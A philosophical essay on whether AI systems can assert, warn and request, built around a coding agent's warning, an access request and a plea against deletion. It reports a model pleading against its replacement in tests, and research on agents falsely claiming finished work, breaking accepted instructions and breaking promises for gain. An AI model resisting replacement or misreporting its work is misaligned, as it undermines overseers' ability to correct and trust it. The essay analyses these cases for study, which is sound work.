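People keep track of how reliable a chatbot is, and some chatbots may be sensitive to this because human raters' assessments shape them during fine-tuning. But Butlin and Viebahn deny that losing credibility is bad for these systems. They say that systems such as LaMDA, a Google language model, and Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot, "do not have interests of their own", so nothing can be good or bad for them. To have interests, a system would probably have to be conscious, or care about some properties of itself or its surroundings. They conclude that fine-tuned models may meet the requirement about function but fail the one about sanctions.

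To show why interests matter, Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer with a button people can press when it gives a wrong reading. After enough presses, it cleans and recalibrates itself. Users keep track of its accuracy, and it responds to their complaints, but it seems absurd to say that it asserts anything or that anyone has punished it.

Most people will agree that a thermometer asserts nothing, but it differs from a speaker in many ways, so it is hard to tell which difference explains this intuition. Williams and Bayne point out that a thermometer can't defend or explain its readings, doesn't switch between describing, joking and asking, and has no robust understanding of what it displays. They think the intuition would begin to weaken if a thermometer had these abilities. If it could explain why its sensor might be unreliable, it might well seem to be telling us something, even if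 we were sure that it cared about nothing.

Another difficulty is that some speakers can't be sanctioned. Suppose a man phones a railway station from a call box, says there is a bomb in the left-luggage office, and hangs up. If he is wrong, the staff can't trust him less next time, because they won't know it is him. He has still warned them. Butlin and Viebahn can reply that their requirement concerns what kind of entity he is, and he is the kind that loses by being known as a liar. That reply seems fair, but it means their account requires that a speaker have something to lose, not that he risk a penalty for each warning.

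### False alarms and improper requests

Butlin and Viebahn discuss only assertion, so their account has to be extended to cover warning and requesting. *A credibility-backed norm for testimony* (Weiner 2020) offers a starting point. Weiner argues that when a speaker's testimony violates its norm, it is appropriate for the speaker to lose some credibility, and with it some power to produce belief. Weiner describes this norm as one of a family whose violation makes it appropriate to lose some power. By analogy, someone who raises false alarms would lose power to put people on their guard, and someone who makes improper requests would lose power to get things by asking.

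For a warning, the function carries over easily. The clause "it will delete the customer table" has a descriptive function if the coding agent's developers trained it to report accurately on code. The penalty needs more care, since a false alarm is not always a fault. Suppose that losing the table would cost the company *L* hours of work, that checking the script takes *c* hours, and that the probability that the script deletes the table is *p*. If a check would prevent the loss, a warning is worth heeding when

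*p* × *L* > *c*.

If *L* is 1,000 hours and *c* is half an hour, *p* only has to exceed 1 in 2,000. An agent that warned whenever *p* passed that threshold could raise a false alarm nearly every time, and an engineer who trusted it less after each one would be penalising it for warning when it should. But the agent should then write "This might delete the customer table". If it writes "will" and the table was never in danger, it deserves to lose credibility, because "will" makes a stronger claim.

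Staying silent can also deserve a penalty. If a ship's lookout sees a rock and says nothing, he has performed no speech act, but the crew will stop taking his silence as a sign that the way is clear. Assertion in general has no norm against silence, since most people are free to keep most truths to themselves. If the coding agent's job includes checking migrations, the engineer can hold a missed danger against it as well as a false alarm.

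A request needs a directive function, not a descriptive one: roughly, it must serve to get the hearer to do something by letting her know that somebody wants it done. The last condition matters because training that simply favoured whatever made engineers grant access might favour sentences that confuse or frighten them, and those sentences would serve to manipulate rather than to request. "Please give me read access to the log folder" could acquire a directive function if training rewarded agents for finishing tasks and clear requests helped them do so. The plea against deletion probably has no such function, because nobody is likely to have trained a system to produce it.

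A request can be improper even though it can't be false. An agent might ask for write access when it needs only to read, hide what the access is for, or ask the same question repeatedly. People who do this lose goodwill, and eventually their colleagues stop feeling that they owe them an answer. The security team can penalise the agent in much the same way, by refusing its requests automatically.

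It is as doubtful here as it was for assertion that any of this is *bad for* the agent. But if a system that pleads against deletion really wanted to continue, it would care about something, and things could go badly for it. So a sincere plea would come from a system that had the interests Butlin and Viebahn find missing, even if the plea lacked the function of a request.

### Standing behind what one says

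Commitment accounts describe an utterance's force by how it changes what people may demand of one another. According to the philosopher Robert Brandom, someone who asserts something commits themselves to it, so others may ask them to justify it. He treats being committed as a social status, and says that such statuses are "instituted by practices governing the taking and treating of individuals as committed" (quoted in Schlangen 2025). Bart Geurts develops a related view in *Communication as Commitment Sharing* (2019), in which a commitment relates two people and a content. A speaker is therefore committed *to somebody* to act on what he has said.

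These accounts suit warnings well, since Searle already described a warning as an undertaking that something is against the hearer's interest. If the agent is warning the engineer that the table is in danger, it should be able to say how it knows. A request commits the speaker to less. Someone who asks his host to open a window cannot then complain that the host has opened it, but he does not have to prove anything. A request mainly affects the hearer, who should either do what the speaker asks or give a reason for refusing.

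AI systems can behave as these accounts say a committed speaker should. Williams and Bayne observe that advanced chatbots defend and explain their statements, mostly avoid contradicting them straight away, and retract them when shown to be wrong. Unlike a smoke alarm, the coding agent could retract a statement by writing "I was wrong, this is a spare copy of the database".

Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*, denies that such behaviour is enough. Drawing on Brandom, he distinguishes following a rule from conforming to a pattern. When adults correct a child, they treat her as answerable for what she said, whereas fine-tuning only adjusts a system until its outputs fit the pattern. So he thinks a language model would not be an asserter even if its outputs had descriptive functions and it could be sanctioned. He calls its outputs "degenerate speech acts",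 which simulate the commitments of assertion although nobody undertakes them.

Brandom's view may not support such a firm verdict. If a community's practices create commitments, a company's engineers already treat the agent as committed when they challenge its warnings, expect it to withdraw bad ones and stop listening after too many mistakes. Sambrotta can answer that a participant must also respond to norms *as* norms, and hold others to them. This is a reasonable demand. He argues that the systems fail to meet it because they learn which words tend to occur together, but that describes pre-training better than it describes training on whether code works.

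Schlangen offers a simpler test, under which something is not a commitment if breaking it can have no consequences. These may range from mild annoyance to loss of status or freedom. This raises the question of sanctions again, because the engineer can be annoyed with the agent, but her annoyance is a consequence for the agent only if it leads to something that matters to the agent.

One could also ask an AI system for evidence instead of relying on the threat of a loss. *Upholding Epistemic Agency* (Jülich, 2026) proposes that AI systems in public life should assert something only when they can supply a warrant that others can inspect and challenge. The coding agent could attach the line of the script that removes the table, which would give the engineer a good reason to stop without wondering whether the agent had anything to lose. Requests have no exact counterpart to this warrant, because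 no document proves that one should grant them, but the agent could at least attach a description of the task it was trying to finish.

### Responsibilities that nobody bears

If speech acts create commitments, someone must hold those commitments. Löhr (2025) argues in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that with sophisticated chatbots there may be no one who does. This would be a responsibility gap, a situation in which we would normally hold someone responsible but no candidate is suitable. Philosophers have mostly discussed such gaps for self-driving cars and autonomous weapons, where the missing responsibility is owed to society at large. The responsibilities that come with speech are *directed*, meaning they are owed to a particular person. If a man promises to mow his neighbour's lawn, he owes it to her, and if he doesn't do it, she may reproach him in a way that a passer-by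 may not.

Löhr imagines Alexa 2.0, a future assistant that keeps learning from its owner after purchase. The owner tells it to turn on the oven at six, but the oven stays off and she comes home to cold food. She complains to Amazon, whose technicians find no fault and remind her that the device is still learning. Amazon is responsible for some things, such as racist remarks, undelivered chocolate, or a device that still hasn't improved after months. But Löhr thinks it would be inappropriate to resent Amazon for Alexa once wrongly saying that the sun was shining. He concludes that treating the chatbot as a proxy for the company cannot fill the gap.

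The database warning could leave the same kind of gap. If it was false and the engineer wasted an afternoon on it, she may feel that somebody owes her an explanation for that particular sentence, but the developer can speak only about the product in general. A request may also leave a gap in what the hearer owes, which Löhr does not discuss. If the engineer ignores the access request, she may have let down the user whose task is waiting, but it is hard to believe that she has wronged the agent. The plea against deletion involves no user, so if she owes anyone an answer, she owes it to the system.

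Löhr argues that we must either broaden our notion of responsibility so that it applies to chatbots or conclude that chatbots do not really speak. In the second case, he says, we have no language for what they do, because words like "state", "promise" and "request" all imply commitments. He prefers to broaden the notion.

The second option is less desperate than he makes it sound. People say a car refuses to start without thinking it owes them a reason, and philosophers already have several terms for machine output that imply no responsibility, including Green and Michel's "signal". *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) suggests studying the human side instead, specifically the conditions under which receivers attribute meaning, agency and normative standing to what they read. This approach would describe much of what happens between the engineer and the agent, but it could not establish whether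 her attributions were correct.

Löhr's example shows a drawback of broadening responsibility. "It is still learning" is an excuse, and an excuse can leave the person who makes it worse off. *Meta Reflection, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* gives the example of a driver who pleads incompetence to escape a speeding fine and may lose his licence. If the excuse works for Alexa, its owner has less reason to treat what it says as anyone's commitment. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, go further, holding that machines' "assertions" can justify belief or action only where people accept responsibility for them. This seems too strong for warnings. An engineer who has seen the agent's last thirty warnings turn out to be right has a reason to open the script, even if everyone involved disclaims responsibility. But this is the kind of reason a reliable instrument gives her,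 and she would still lack the assurance a person gives by taking responsibility for what he says.

### Expressing a belief, and nearly asserting one

On expressionist accounts, a speaker needs a state of mind, and penalties are irrelevant. Liars assert things they don't believe, so the usual requirement is only that a speaker be able to have beliefs. Bernard Williams wrote in 1973 that our concept of assertion involves "deciding to say something which does or does not mirror what you believe".

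Williams and Bayne reply that having beliefs may be a matter of degree. They cite experiments in which researchers found internal states that tracked whether a statement was true, and changed the model's answers by altering those states. They also mention states that represent a task, such as translating into Spanish, and that trigger the task when researchers activate them. The truth-tracking states bear on warnings, since someone who warns expresses a belief. The task states bear less closely on requests, since they represent the model's own task, while a request expresses a desire that *somebody else* do something.

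Corvi and colleagues report that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel consider it inappropriate for language systems to produce expressives (such as expressions of joy), commissives or declarations, because the systems lack bodies and psychology. Informative warnings and simple requests belong to none of these classes. "Please do not delete me" has the form of a request, but a reader who takes it as a plea also hears distress in it, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's reason for excluding expressives seems to apply to that distress.

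Even if machines don't assert, they may do something similar. In 2018, Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller proposed calling it "quasi-testimony", or quasi-assertion. On their definition, which Williams and Bayne quote, a machine's output qualifies if and only if people designed the machine so that the output comes across sufficiently like testimony, and the output conforms to an epistemic norm that is similar to, or derived from, a norm for human testimony. Examples include loudspeaker announcements and the dates that cameras print on photographs.

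By this standard, "Please mind the gap" on a station platform would be a quasi-warning, and so would the database warning if it met a suitable standard of accuracy. A quasi-request would need a norm about what it is proper to ask for in place of the epistemic norm. The drawback is that the category requires so little that it groups the coding agent with a recorded announcement, which cannot explain its own warning.

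Williams and Bayne use the category of proto-assertion for speakers who are partway to being able to assert. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when someone asks what she did today has some of the abilities that assertion requires, but has them imperfectly. Williams and Bayne think chatbots are also partway there, with a different mixture of abilities. In their view, chatbots' failure to meet Butlin and Viebahn's condition about interests leaves them short of full assertion but doesn't rule out proto-assertion. The toddler in their example also says "book!" to get someone to read to her, which suggests that there are proto-requests as well.

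Green and Michel doubt that anything can be a speech act to some degree, since promising and betting don't come in degrees. Both sides may be right. A child learns to walk gradually, but there is a definite answer to whether she crossed the room. Similarly, the ability to warn might come in degrees even if, for practical purposes, the engineer has to decide whether the agent warned her on Tuesday.

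In *Rethinking Illocutionary Force in the Age of AI*, Marsili (2025) argues that philosophers disagree about whether machines perform illocutionary acts largely because they disagree about what force is. He argues that machine utterances satisfy different conceptions of force to different degrees, and he doesn't choose among them. In *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI*, he makes the same case for assertion. This explains why people feel both that chatbots say things and that they don't. It does not settle what to do when a practical decision depends on one conception, for example if the engineer wanted to know whether anyone had vouched for the warning.

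### Memory, reputation and training

Butlin and Viebahn's article, accepted by the philosophy journal *Ergo* in April 2024, discusses chatbots. Agents in 2025 and 2026 often have managed memory, which stores notes from one session for use in later ones. This affects whether a system is sensitive to its credibility. A chatbot without memory could respond to lost trust only through further training. The coding agent can record that its last warning was false and that the engineer now checks everything it says. It can then quote the relevant line of the script on Friday because of what happened on Tuesday.

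That is a real change, but it makes the agent more like an instrument with a record of its past readings than a speaker with something to lose. It is also unclear who has the reputation. If the company installs a new model and gives it the old notes, the new model inherits distrust it did nothing to earn, and nobody can sanction the old one. A human reputation works as a sanction partly because it stays with the same person.

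Memory may even encourage commitments that nobody keeps. *Empty Commitments* (2026) concerns agents that make promises in conversation that depend on an ability they lack. For example, an agent might add to its warning "I'll alert you if anyone else tries to run this" when it has no means of watching. The paper also cites research in which agents broke instructions they had accepted, claimed to have finished work they had not, and, in strategic settings, broke public promises for gain. Reputation can discourage this only if others can detect the breach and impose a penalty larger than the gain.

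Training penalties look more like sanctions because they change the system, but they do not always punish falsehood. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that human feedback rewards politeness to users whether or not the output is true, so a model with no access to a calendar will say that the meeting is at three. Training on results that a program can check is stricter, and an agent that misreads a migration may well score badly. Even so, a low score just makes some outputs less likely in future. Recalibrating the thermometer also made its errors less likely, and that was supposed to be a case without sanctions.

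The best argument for changing the verdict rests on the agent's aims. Suppose the agent represents finishing its task as an aim, predicts that the security team will cut off its access if it keeps making needless requests, and therefore asks only for what it needs. Losing the power to ask would then frustrate that aim. On a thin notion of interests, this is bad for the agent, so it can be sanctioned. Butlin and Viebahn required that a system care about something, and pursuing an aim for the length of a task may not amount to caring. Still, the thermometer has no aim that a loss of trust could frustrate, so agents are somewhat closer to meeting the condition, even though no one has shown that they are conscious.

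The table applies each theory to the three running cases, assuming an agent with memory and task training. The theories mostly concern assertion, so the verdicts on warnings and requests are extensions of them.

| Theory | Database warning | Access request | Plea against deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention (Grice, Strawson) | Possible if the agent aims to be understood | Somewhat likelier, since it aims only at an action | Little sign of the intention |
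| Convention | Only through an official device such as the "blocker" tag | Yes through an official form, otherwise no | No, unless a procedure exists |
| Function and sanctions (Butlin and Viebahn) | Has the function; sanctions doubtful | May have the function; sanctions doubtful | Probably lacks the function |
| Commitment (Brandom, Geurts) | Partly, since the agent can defend and withdraw it | Partly, but the answer may be owed to the user | Only if someone can owe the system an answer |
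| Expression | Yes if the agent can have beliefs | Yes if it can have desires, which is less clear | Yes if it can want to continue |
| Quasi-assertion (Freiman and Miller) | A quasi-warning, if accurate enough | A quasi-request, under a norm of propriety | No, if nobody designed the system to produce it |
| Proto-assertion (Williams and Bayne) | A proto-warning | A proto-request | Doubtful if it is an isolated sentence |

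## Whose warning or request it is

People often receive warnings and requests through somebody other than the person making them. A receptionist who says "The doctor asks you not to eat after midnight" passes on the doctor's request, whether or not she cares what the patient eats. An AI system might likewise be what Strawson called a "mouthpiece" for somebody who supplies the intentions and is responsible for the result.

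The sociologist Erving Goffman argued that the word "speaker" conflates several roles. As Wee explains in *Automation in Communication*, the person who delivers a message may not have composed it, and the views in it may belong to a third person. Unlike a receptionist reading from a card, the coding agent both composes and delivers its messages, but it may need someone to speak for. Philosophers call this party the principal, and the one who speaks for it the proxy.

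### A child, a council and a police robot

Nickel (2013), in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, applied the idea to programs that turn data into sentences, such as the one behind Google's route directions. When asked for directions from Amsterdam to Irkutsk, the program produces a long list of instructions that perhaps no human has ever considered. No engineer composed them, and the program can't vouch for them. Nickel therefore divides the author's job. The machine supplies the content, and the force of the utterance traces back to a responsible person or company or, he allows, to nobody.

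His model is a father, Bart, who sends his eight-year-old daughter Lisa to buy a bag of whole wheat flour. Bart doesn't know the price or the brands, so he leaves these details to Lisa. She needs enough sense to deal with a shopkeeper about flour, but not the general competence of an adult. If anyone later asks why she bought whole wheat flour, Bart is the one to answer.

The access request fits this model well. A user has given the agent a task, and the agent asks for the log folder much as Lisa might ask the shopkeeper to get a bag down from a high shelf. Bart never told her to ask for that, but doing so is part of the errand. The request is therefore the user's, and the user's desire gives the engineer a reason to grant it. If Lisa also asked for a sweet, that would be her own idea, and an agent that asked to see the payroll would likewise have gone beyond its task.

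A proxy can even disagree with its principal. Following the philosopher Kirk Ludwig, Green and Michel describe a spokesperson who announces that the city council approves the money for a new bus station. She isn't approving the money herself and has no power to do so alone. She may even have voted against the station.

Green and Michel add that a proxy doesn't need the nested intentions Grice required. They imagine a letter from Missouri's tax department telling a taxpayer that she still owes $198 and that her bill will rise by 10% if she doesn't pay by the end of June. The clerk who wrote it may not have thought about whether she would recognise his intentions. Green and Michel think the letter still contains assertions, a warning and a request, because the state is already committed to demanding the tax from everyone who owes it, and the clerk only applies that commitment to her. A company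 could also commit itself in advance, by adopting a rule that engineers must be told about any script that would destroy customer data. The database warning would then apply that rule to one migration, and the company would be warning its engineer.

Green and Michel then replace the clerk with a machine. A camera system that automatically mails speeding fines signals that a driver owes 50 euros, but they doubt that it asserts this, because it has no objectives. Their imaginary police robot, RobotCop, patrols a German motorway, stops speeding drivers, asks about their circumstances, and decides whether to fine them up to 20 euros or let them off with a warning. They argue that its behaviour justifies crediting it with beliefs and objectives. Since it also speaks for the police within the police's commitments, they conclude that it performs speech acts on the department's behalf. They claim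 only that such a robot is technologically possible.

Their formal argument needs repair. One premise is that any machine that signals on its principal's behalf, within the principal's commitments, performs speech acts and has communicative objectives. But the camera system in their own example signals in this way, so the premise implies that it has communicative objectives, which they deny. They could restrict the premise to machines that have such objectives, but then the argument works only if RobotCop has them.

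A Kantian sceptic, who thinks that an artefact has only the goals its makers give it, will deny this. On the sceptic's view, RobotCop works just as a chatbot does, by predicting the most likely sounds given its training and the present stimulus. A human officer can misread a number plate or deliberately write down the wrong number, but RobotCop can only malfunction.

Green and Michel describe a RobotCop that lies. When a driver disputes the charge, it sometimes claims to have a radar reading whether or not it does. They took the idea from Volkswagen, whose engineers designed cars to mask their emissions during tests. This doesn't answer the sceptic, because the designers planned the deception. Nickel has a similar case, in which a coffee retailer pays engineers to make a navigation system guide drivers past its shops. The directions are insincere, but the retailer is the one deceiving the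 drivers. So the sceptic may be right that RobotCop never speaks for itself. Even then, it might still deliver the police's warning as a proxy that can't disobey.

A bigger problem is that RobotCop gives a conventional kind of warning. When an officer lets a driver off with a warning, she issues an official caution, which is as conventional as a final written warning. But Green and Michel maintain that warning is *not* a conventional act, and they need this claim to answer the objection that anything at all could be deputised to do what RobotCop does. A better example would be RobotCop telling a driver that there is ice on the next bridge, which it could do because it receives weather forecasts. No procedure is needed to make that a warning.

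### Conduits and deputies

The police stand behind whatever RobotCop says on the job. Williams and Bayne object that nobody stands behind a general-purpose chatbot in this way. When Siri reads out a text message from someone's brother, the brother is the principal. But if a student asks a chatbot whether a mushroom is edible and it replies "Don't eat that", the reply has no principal. The developer knows nothing about that mushroom and may have told users to check the chatbot's answers.

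Even when there is a likely principal, warnings raise a difficulty that requests do not. Suppose the engineer runs the coding agent herself. If it asks the security team for access, she is the obvious principal. But if it warns *her* about the migration, she can't be the principal, because she would be warning herself of a danger she doesn't know about. People do leave themselves warnings, such as a note on a faulty oven, but only about dangers they already know about. The principal would have to be her company or the developer, but neither knows about the script.

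People sometimes get advice that has no principal. Wee cites John Du Bois's account of a form of divination among the Yoruba of Nigeria. The diviner shakes a basket of sixteen cowrie shells, and the number that come out facing up selects a set of verses, which he recites from memory until the client finds one that seems relevant. A client about to travel might take a verse as a warning, but the diviner did not choose it as a warning. Du Bois concluded that language of this kind can eliminate the speaker's responsibility. A chatbot's reply depends much more closely on the question than the verse does, but it may also lack a principal.

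Butlin and Viebahn raise a dilemma that applies even when the principal is clear. Some proxies just read from a script, so the principal makes the assertion and the proxy is a conduit. Others have more freedom, such as a press officer taking questions. She makes claims of her own about what the principal believes, and people can hold it against her if she gets this wrong. Treating an AI system as a conduit puts it on a level with a talking clock, and seems to leave out most of what it does. If it is instead like the press officer, it needs the understanding and attitudes that were in doubt, and it must be open to sanctions.

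These don't seem to be the only possibilities. Suppose a customer signs a blank cheque and the shop's till prints the amount on it. The customer is ordering his bank to pay that sum. The till does more than pass on the order, because it works out the sum, but it makes no claim about what the customer wants. An AI system could fill in the content of a company's warnings in the same way, if the company had endorsed them in advance. The drawback is that the company, like the customer, would have endorsed something it hadn't seen.

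### The chatbot and the bereavement fare

Nickel foresaw in 2013 that a company might try to avoid this consequence. He imagined an airline whose automated system sold tickets without accounting for recent price rises. The airline might claim that the sales didn't bind it, because they didn't reflect its intentions. In 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected a similar argument from a real airline.

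The case was the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After their grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the reply linked to a page with the airline's policy, which did not cover completed travel. Moffatt relied on the chatbot, bought two full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused the refund.

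Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal said the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was just part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for all of it. Customers had no reason to think that one part was less accurate than another. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

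The tribunal didn't have to find that anybody meant what the chatbot wrote, because the claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which requires carelessness rather than an intention to mislead. The airline's policy was the opposite of what the chatbot said. By Green and Michel's standard, the chatbot was therefore speaking outside the airline's commitments, so their account gives no reason to think that it performed a speech act for Air Canada. The airline still had to pay, which shows that a tribunal can decide who is responsible for a machine's words without deciding who, if anyone, performed a speech act.

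People assigned responsibility in this way long before chatbots. Wee describes a case the anthropologist Alessandro Duranti recorded in Samoa. An orator announced that a newly re-elected official would bring goods to the village, and the village spent a great deal on preparations, but the visit never happened. A formal meeting held the orator responsible for the embarrassment, whatever he had intended, and considered a heavy fine and even expulsion.

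A later German ruling agrees with the Canadian one. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes a consumer organisation's complaint that a chatbot on the website of two doctors' beauty-treatment company falsely called them specialists in aesthetic medicine or surgery. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm refused to treat the chatbot as a third party, held the doctors responsible for its claims regardless of what data it had been given, and prohibited the claims. The court also allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, so the ruling may not stand.

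DLA Piper found no similar decision in the United States as of June 2026. But a 2025 California law bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused a harm autonomously. They may still dispute causation and whether they could have foreseen the harm. The firm sees a possible trend towards courts effectively holding companies strictly liable for what their chatbots say. Such liability would go further than the Canadian decision, which was based on Air Canada's failure to take reasonable care.

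If the coding agent gave a client a false warning and the client lost money by heeding it, these rulings would encourage the client to blame the company. A request can't be false, but it can include a false statement, such as "Your colleague needs this today", and the company might be held responsible for that too.

### Make-believe warnings

Mallory's fictionalism does not require a principal. On his account, nobody has really spoken, and the user makes believe that a fictional character has. His main example is ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to parody a psychotherapist. It mostly repeated what patients typed and asked how that made them feel. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him build it, but after a few exchanges she asked him to leave the room. He concluded that such programs could induce delusions in normal people. Mallory thinks the secretary knew ELIZA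 was a program. If she had believed it was an intelligent being, she might have worried about switching the computer off at night. He thinks she was more like someone who cries at the theatre and would rather not have a colleague watching.

Warnings in plays don't usually give the audience a reason to do anything. When a character cries that there is a murderer behind the door, the audience doesn't need to hide. But players can learn about the world from some games of make-believe. People can pretend to question a Ouija board or Siri, and the pretence may be equally vivid, but only Siri is a good way to find out when a film starts, because of how the two work. Similarly, a calculator's display reliably matches the right answer, so someone who "asks" it for a sum can use the result outside the game.

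A make-believe warning can therefore give a real reason to act if the text depends on the danger in the right way. The coding agent's message depends on what is in the script, so the engineer has a reason to stop even if the warning is fictional. The make-believe may help her interpret the words, but it doesn't give her the reason. Someone who refused to join in and treated the message like a gauge reading would have the same reason to stop.

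A make-believe request gives the engineer less reason to act. A fictional character's wish for access to the log folder gives her no more reason to act than a doll's thirst gives a parent to buy milk. She can still learn from the fiction that a real user's task has stalled. The plea against deletion involves no such task, so she can learn nothing from the fiction unless the system really has that wish.

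It is also doubtful that everyone who reads such a plea is pretending. Mallory interprets the secretary's lack of concern about the off switch as a sign that she was only pretending, but an operator who delays a deletion because of the plea is concerned about the off switch. She needn't be deluded, since she may be unsure whether there is anyone to harm, and "make-believe" describes that uncertainty poorly.

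Williams and Bayne object that fictionalism puts advanced chatbots in the same class as calculators. Mallory accepts this and compares the improvement in chatbots to that in computer-game characters, which have become more convincing but no more real. But if the coding agent withdraws its warning on learning that the database is a spare copy, the improvement goes beyond seeming more convincing, because its warnings also track the danger better. Mallory restricted his account to the chatbots of 2023 and allowed that later systems might have intentions, so he could agree that some agents need a different account.

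### Half a warning

Williams and Bayne prefer to call both chatbots and toddlers who are learning to talk proto-asserters. Neither a proxy nor a fictional character is a good model for such a toddler, because she isn't speaking for her parents and they aren't pretending that she speaks. She may say "dino!" at the right pictures with a very confused idea of what a dinosaur is. She can learn from being told "that's not a dinosaur, that's a rhinoceros" long before she cares about her reputation for accuracy.

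Green and Michel's view that speech acts do not come in degrees is most convincing for acts with definite consequences. If someone bets £10 on a horse and it loses, he either owes the money or he doesn't. The view is less convincing for warnings and requests, because much of what they do is give people reasons, which can be weak or strong. A father who hears his toddler cry "hot!" has some reason to look at the stove, whether or not she has managed to warn him. A definite answer is necessary only when something else depends on it, such as when an insurance policy pays out only if nobody warned the company.

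A toddler's proto-warning might develop like this. At first she says "hot!" whenever she sees the stove, which only labels it. Later she says it when her baby brother reaches for the stove, while looking at him. Later still, she says it only when the stove is on, and if he ignores her, she says "ow!" and pulls his hand away. By then she has connected the stove with harm, addressed somebody, and shown some idea of what would happen to him. Picking the day on which she began to warn would be arbitrary.

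When the toddler says "Book!" to get a story, she may be making only a proto-request, because she doesn't understand that the adult is free to refuse.

Unlike the toddler, who clearly wants her book but can barely ask for it, the coding agent asks fluently and can respond sensibly to a refusal, but it is doubtful whether it wants anything. "Proto-request" covers both cases, so the label is not much use to the engineer until she knows which features are missing.

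In the access request, a desire is the feature most likely to be missing, and the user can supply it. Suppose a father sends his toddler to tell her grandmother "Tea!" The toddler delivers his whole invitation, although she has only some of the abilities that inviting requires. Similarly, the agent's message could be a proto-request from the agent and a complete request from the user.

### A plea that nobody authorised

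The plea against deletion has no user to complete it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on testing published in May 2025, reports that in tests where the model faced replacement, it pleaded with the people who would make the decision. Anthropic had trained the model, and its testers had set up the situation, but it doesn't follow that either had authorised the model to plead on their behalf.

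Authorisation can be quite general, as Bart's was. If an agent writes "Please don't shut me down yet, the backup is half finished", its user could well be the principal, because the request serves the task he set. But if the company were the principal of a plea that serves no task, it would be asking itself to reverse its own decision. An employee who read the plea might argue for keeping the model, but she would be making her own request, which would not show whose the original plea was.

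The company might still have to answer for what such a message did. *The AI agent that bit back*, an article from the Berlin research institute HIIG, discusses the Shambaugh case, which involved a defamatory statement by an AI agent. It suggests that where no human has decided what an agent will say, accountability may be better placed at the level of the system's design. That is a reasonable way to decide who should prevent or repair the harm. But a company can be accountable for a message without having made it, just as an owner may have to pay for a dog's bite.

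There is no principal whose desire the plea could express, so if it is a request at all, it must be the system's own. Even a proto-request like the toddler's requires some desire, however simple. Sending the plea to people who could grant it is more like requesting than printing it to nobody in particular, but it doesn't establish that the system has such a desire, because a model that had learned from stories about threatened machines might also write to the person in charge.

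## When the audience cannot tell whether anything was meant

In *Large Language Models in Large Language Games*, Cousens asks how office correspondence changes when readers often can't tell whether a person or a language model wrote an email. An employee might open an email that promises her a bonus, orders her to cancel a delivery or offers her a new post. Until recently, she could assume that somebody had promised, ordered or offered something. Now she can't assume this, because a language model may have written the email.

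Cousens thinks this leaves people with two unattractive responses. The restrictive response is to count an online message as a promise or an order only if they know that a human wrote it. This keeps the traditional view that speech acts require a speaker's intention, but people could hardly promise or order anything by email any more. The expansive response is to treat a model's "promises" and "orders" as real. Email then works as before, but theorists have to give up the intention requirement, and they may have to accept that people also perform speech acts without intending to. Focusing on the audience instead of the speaker doesn't help much, because theories that require uptake usually explain it as recognising the speaker's intention, and the employee can't confidently recognise an intention that may not exist.

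In 2024 Fisher argued for labelling synthetic content. Cousens agrees with Fisher that mixing human and machine text threatens ordinary speech practices. A label would tell the employee who or what wrote her email. It would not help the engineer with the coding agent, because she already knows that a machine wrote "Do not run this migration" and is unsure whether the machine meant it.

Cousens's own solution uses David Lewis's idea of a conversational score. Lewis compared a conversation to a game in which each move changes what the players may take for granted and what they may do next. Cousens proposes that an utterance gets its force from what it contributes to this score, rather than from the speaker's intention or the audience's uptake. Once the database warning is part of the score, an engineer who runs the script anyway owes an explanation, whoever or whatever wrote the warning.

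This describes office life well, but something has to determine what a message contributes to the score. The proposal is close to the view that uptake settles the act if participants determine the contribution by how they treat the message, and close to a conventional theory if rules determine it. The score also seems more useful for warnings and orders than for the plea against deletion. It can record that the words "Please do not delete me" now call for an answer, but the operator wants to know whether anyone is making the plea.

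### Four possibilities

The engineer may or may not take the database message as a warning, and the agent may or may not have intended it as one. Theories that make the speaker's intention sufficient and theories that give the main role to uptake disagree in only some of these four cases.

| | She takes it as a warning | She does not take it as a warning |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent intended a warning** | Both views: the agent warned her. | Intention view: it warned her and she missed it. Uptake view: it only tried to warn her. |
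| **The agent intended nothing** | Intention view: it did not warn her, and she read a warning into its words. Uptake view: it warned her if uptake is a way of treating the words, but not if uptake is recognition of an intention. | Both views: nobody warned her, though the table may still be in danger. |

The engineer can usually tell whether she is taking the message as a warning, but she can't tell whether the system meant it as one. If she refuses to take it as a warning because a machine wrote it, she may be ignoring a speaker, and if she accepts it as one, she may be crediting a program with an act it never performed.

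How much either mistake matters depends on what she does next. She could decline to call the message a warning and still open the script to look for the command. What she calls the access request is harder to separate from how she responds to it, because part of her reason for opening the folder may be that somebody has asked her to.

### Presuming without believing

Employees have to answer emails without proof that anybody meant them. Bach and Harnish describe how hearers interpret speech without such proof. A hearer starts from the words, works out what they mean on this occasion and what the speaker is saying with them, and then infers what the speaker is doing in saying it. The words alone can't support that last inference, because somebody who says "Do not run this migration" might be practising English or reciting a line.

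The communicative presumption supports this. It is the belief, shared throughout a linguistic community, that a member who says something to another member has some recognisable illocutionary intent. It doesn't specify which intent the speaker has. It holds by default, so ordinary speakers don't have to do anything to invoke it. A man who mimics a friend and sees that his hearer hasn't noticed has to do something special to show that he is *not* telling her anything.

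Bach and Harnish call this presumption a belief. If it must be a belief, the engineer loses it as soon as she seriously doubts that the agent intends anything. But people can presume things they don't believe. A juror may presume the defendant innocent while privately thinking that the odds are about even. The engineer could likewise read the agent's message as she would a colleague's and let it guide what she does next, while remaining ready to stop if she learns that the agent attaches the same sentence to every script.

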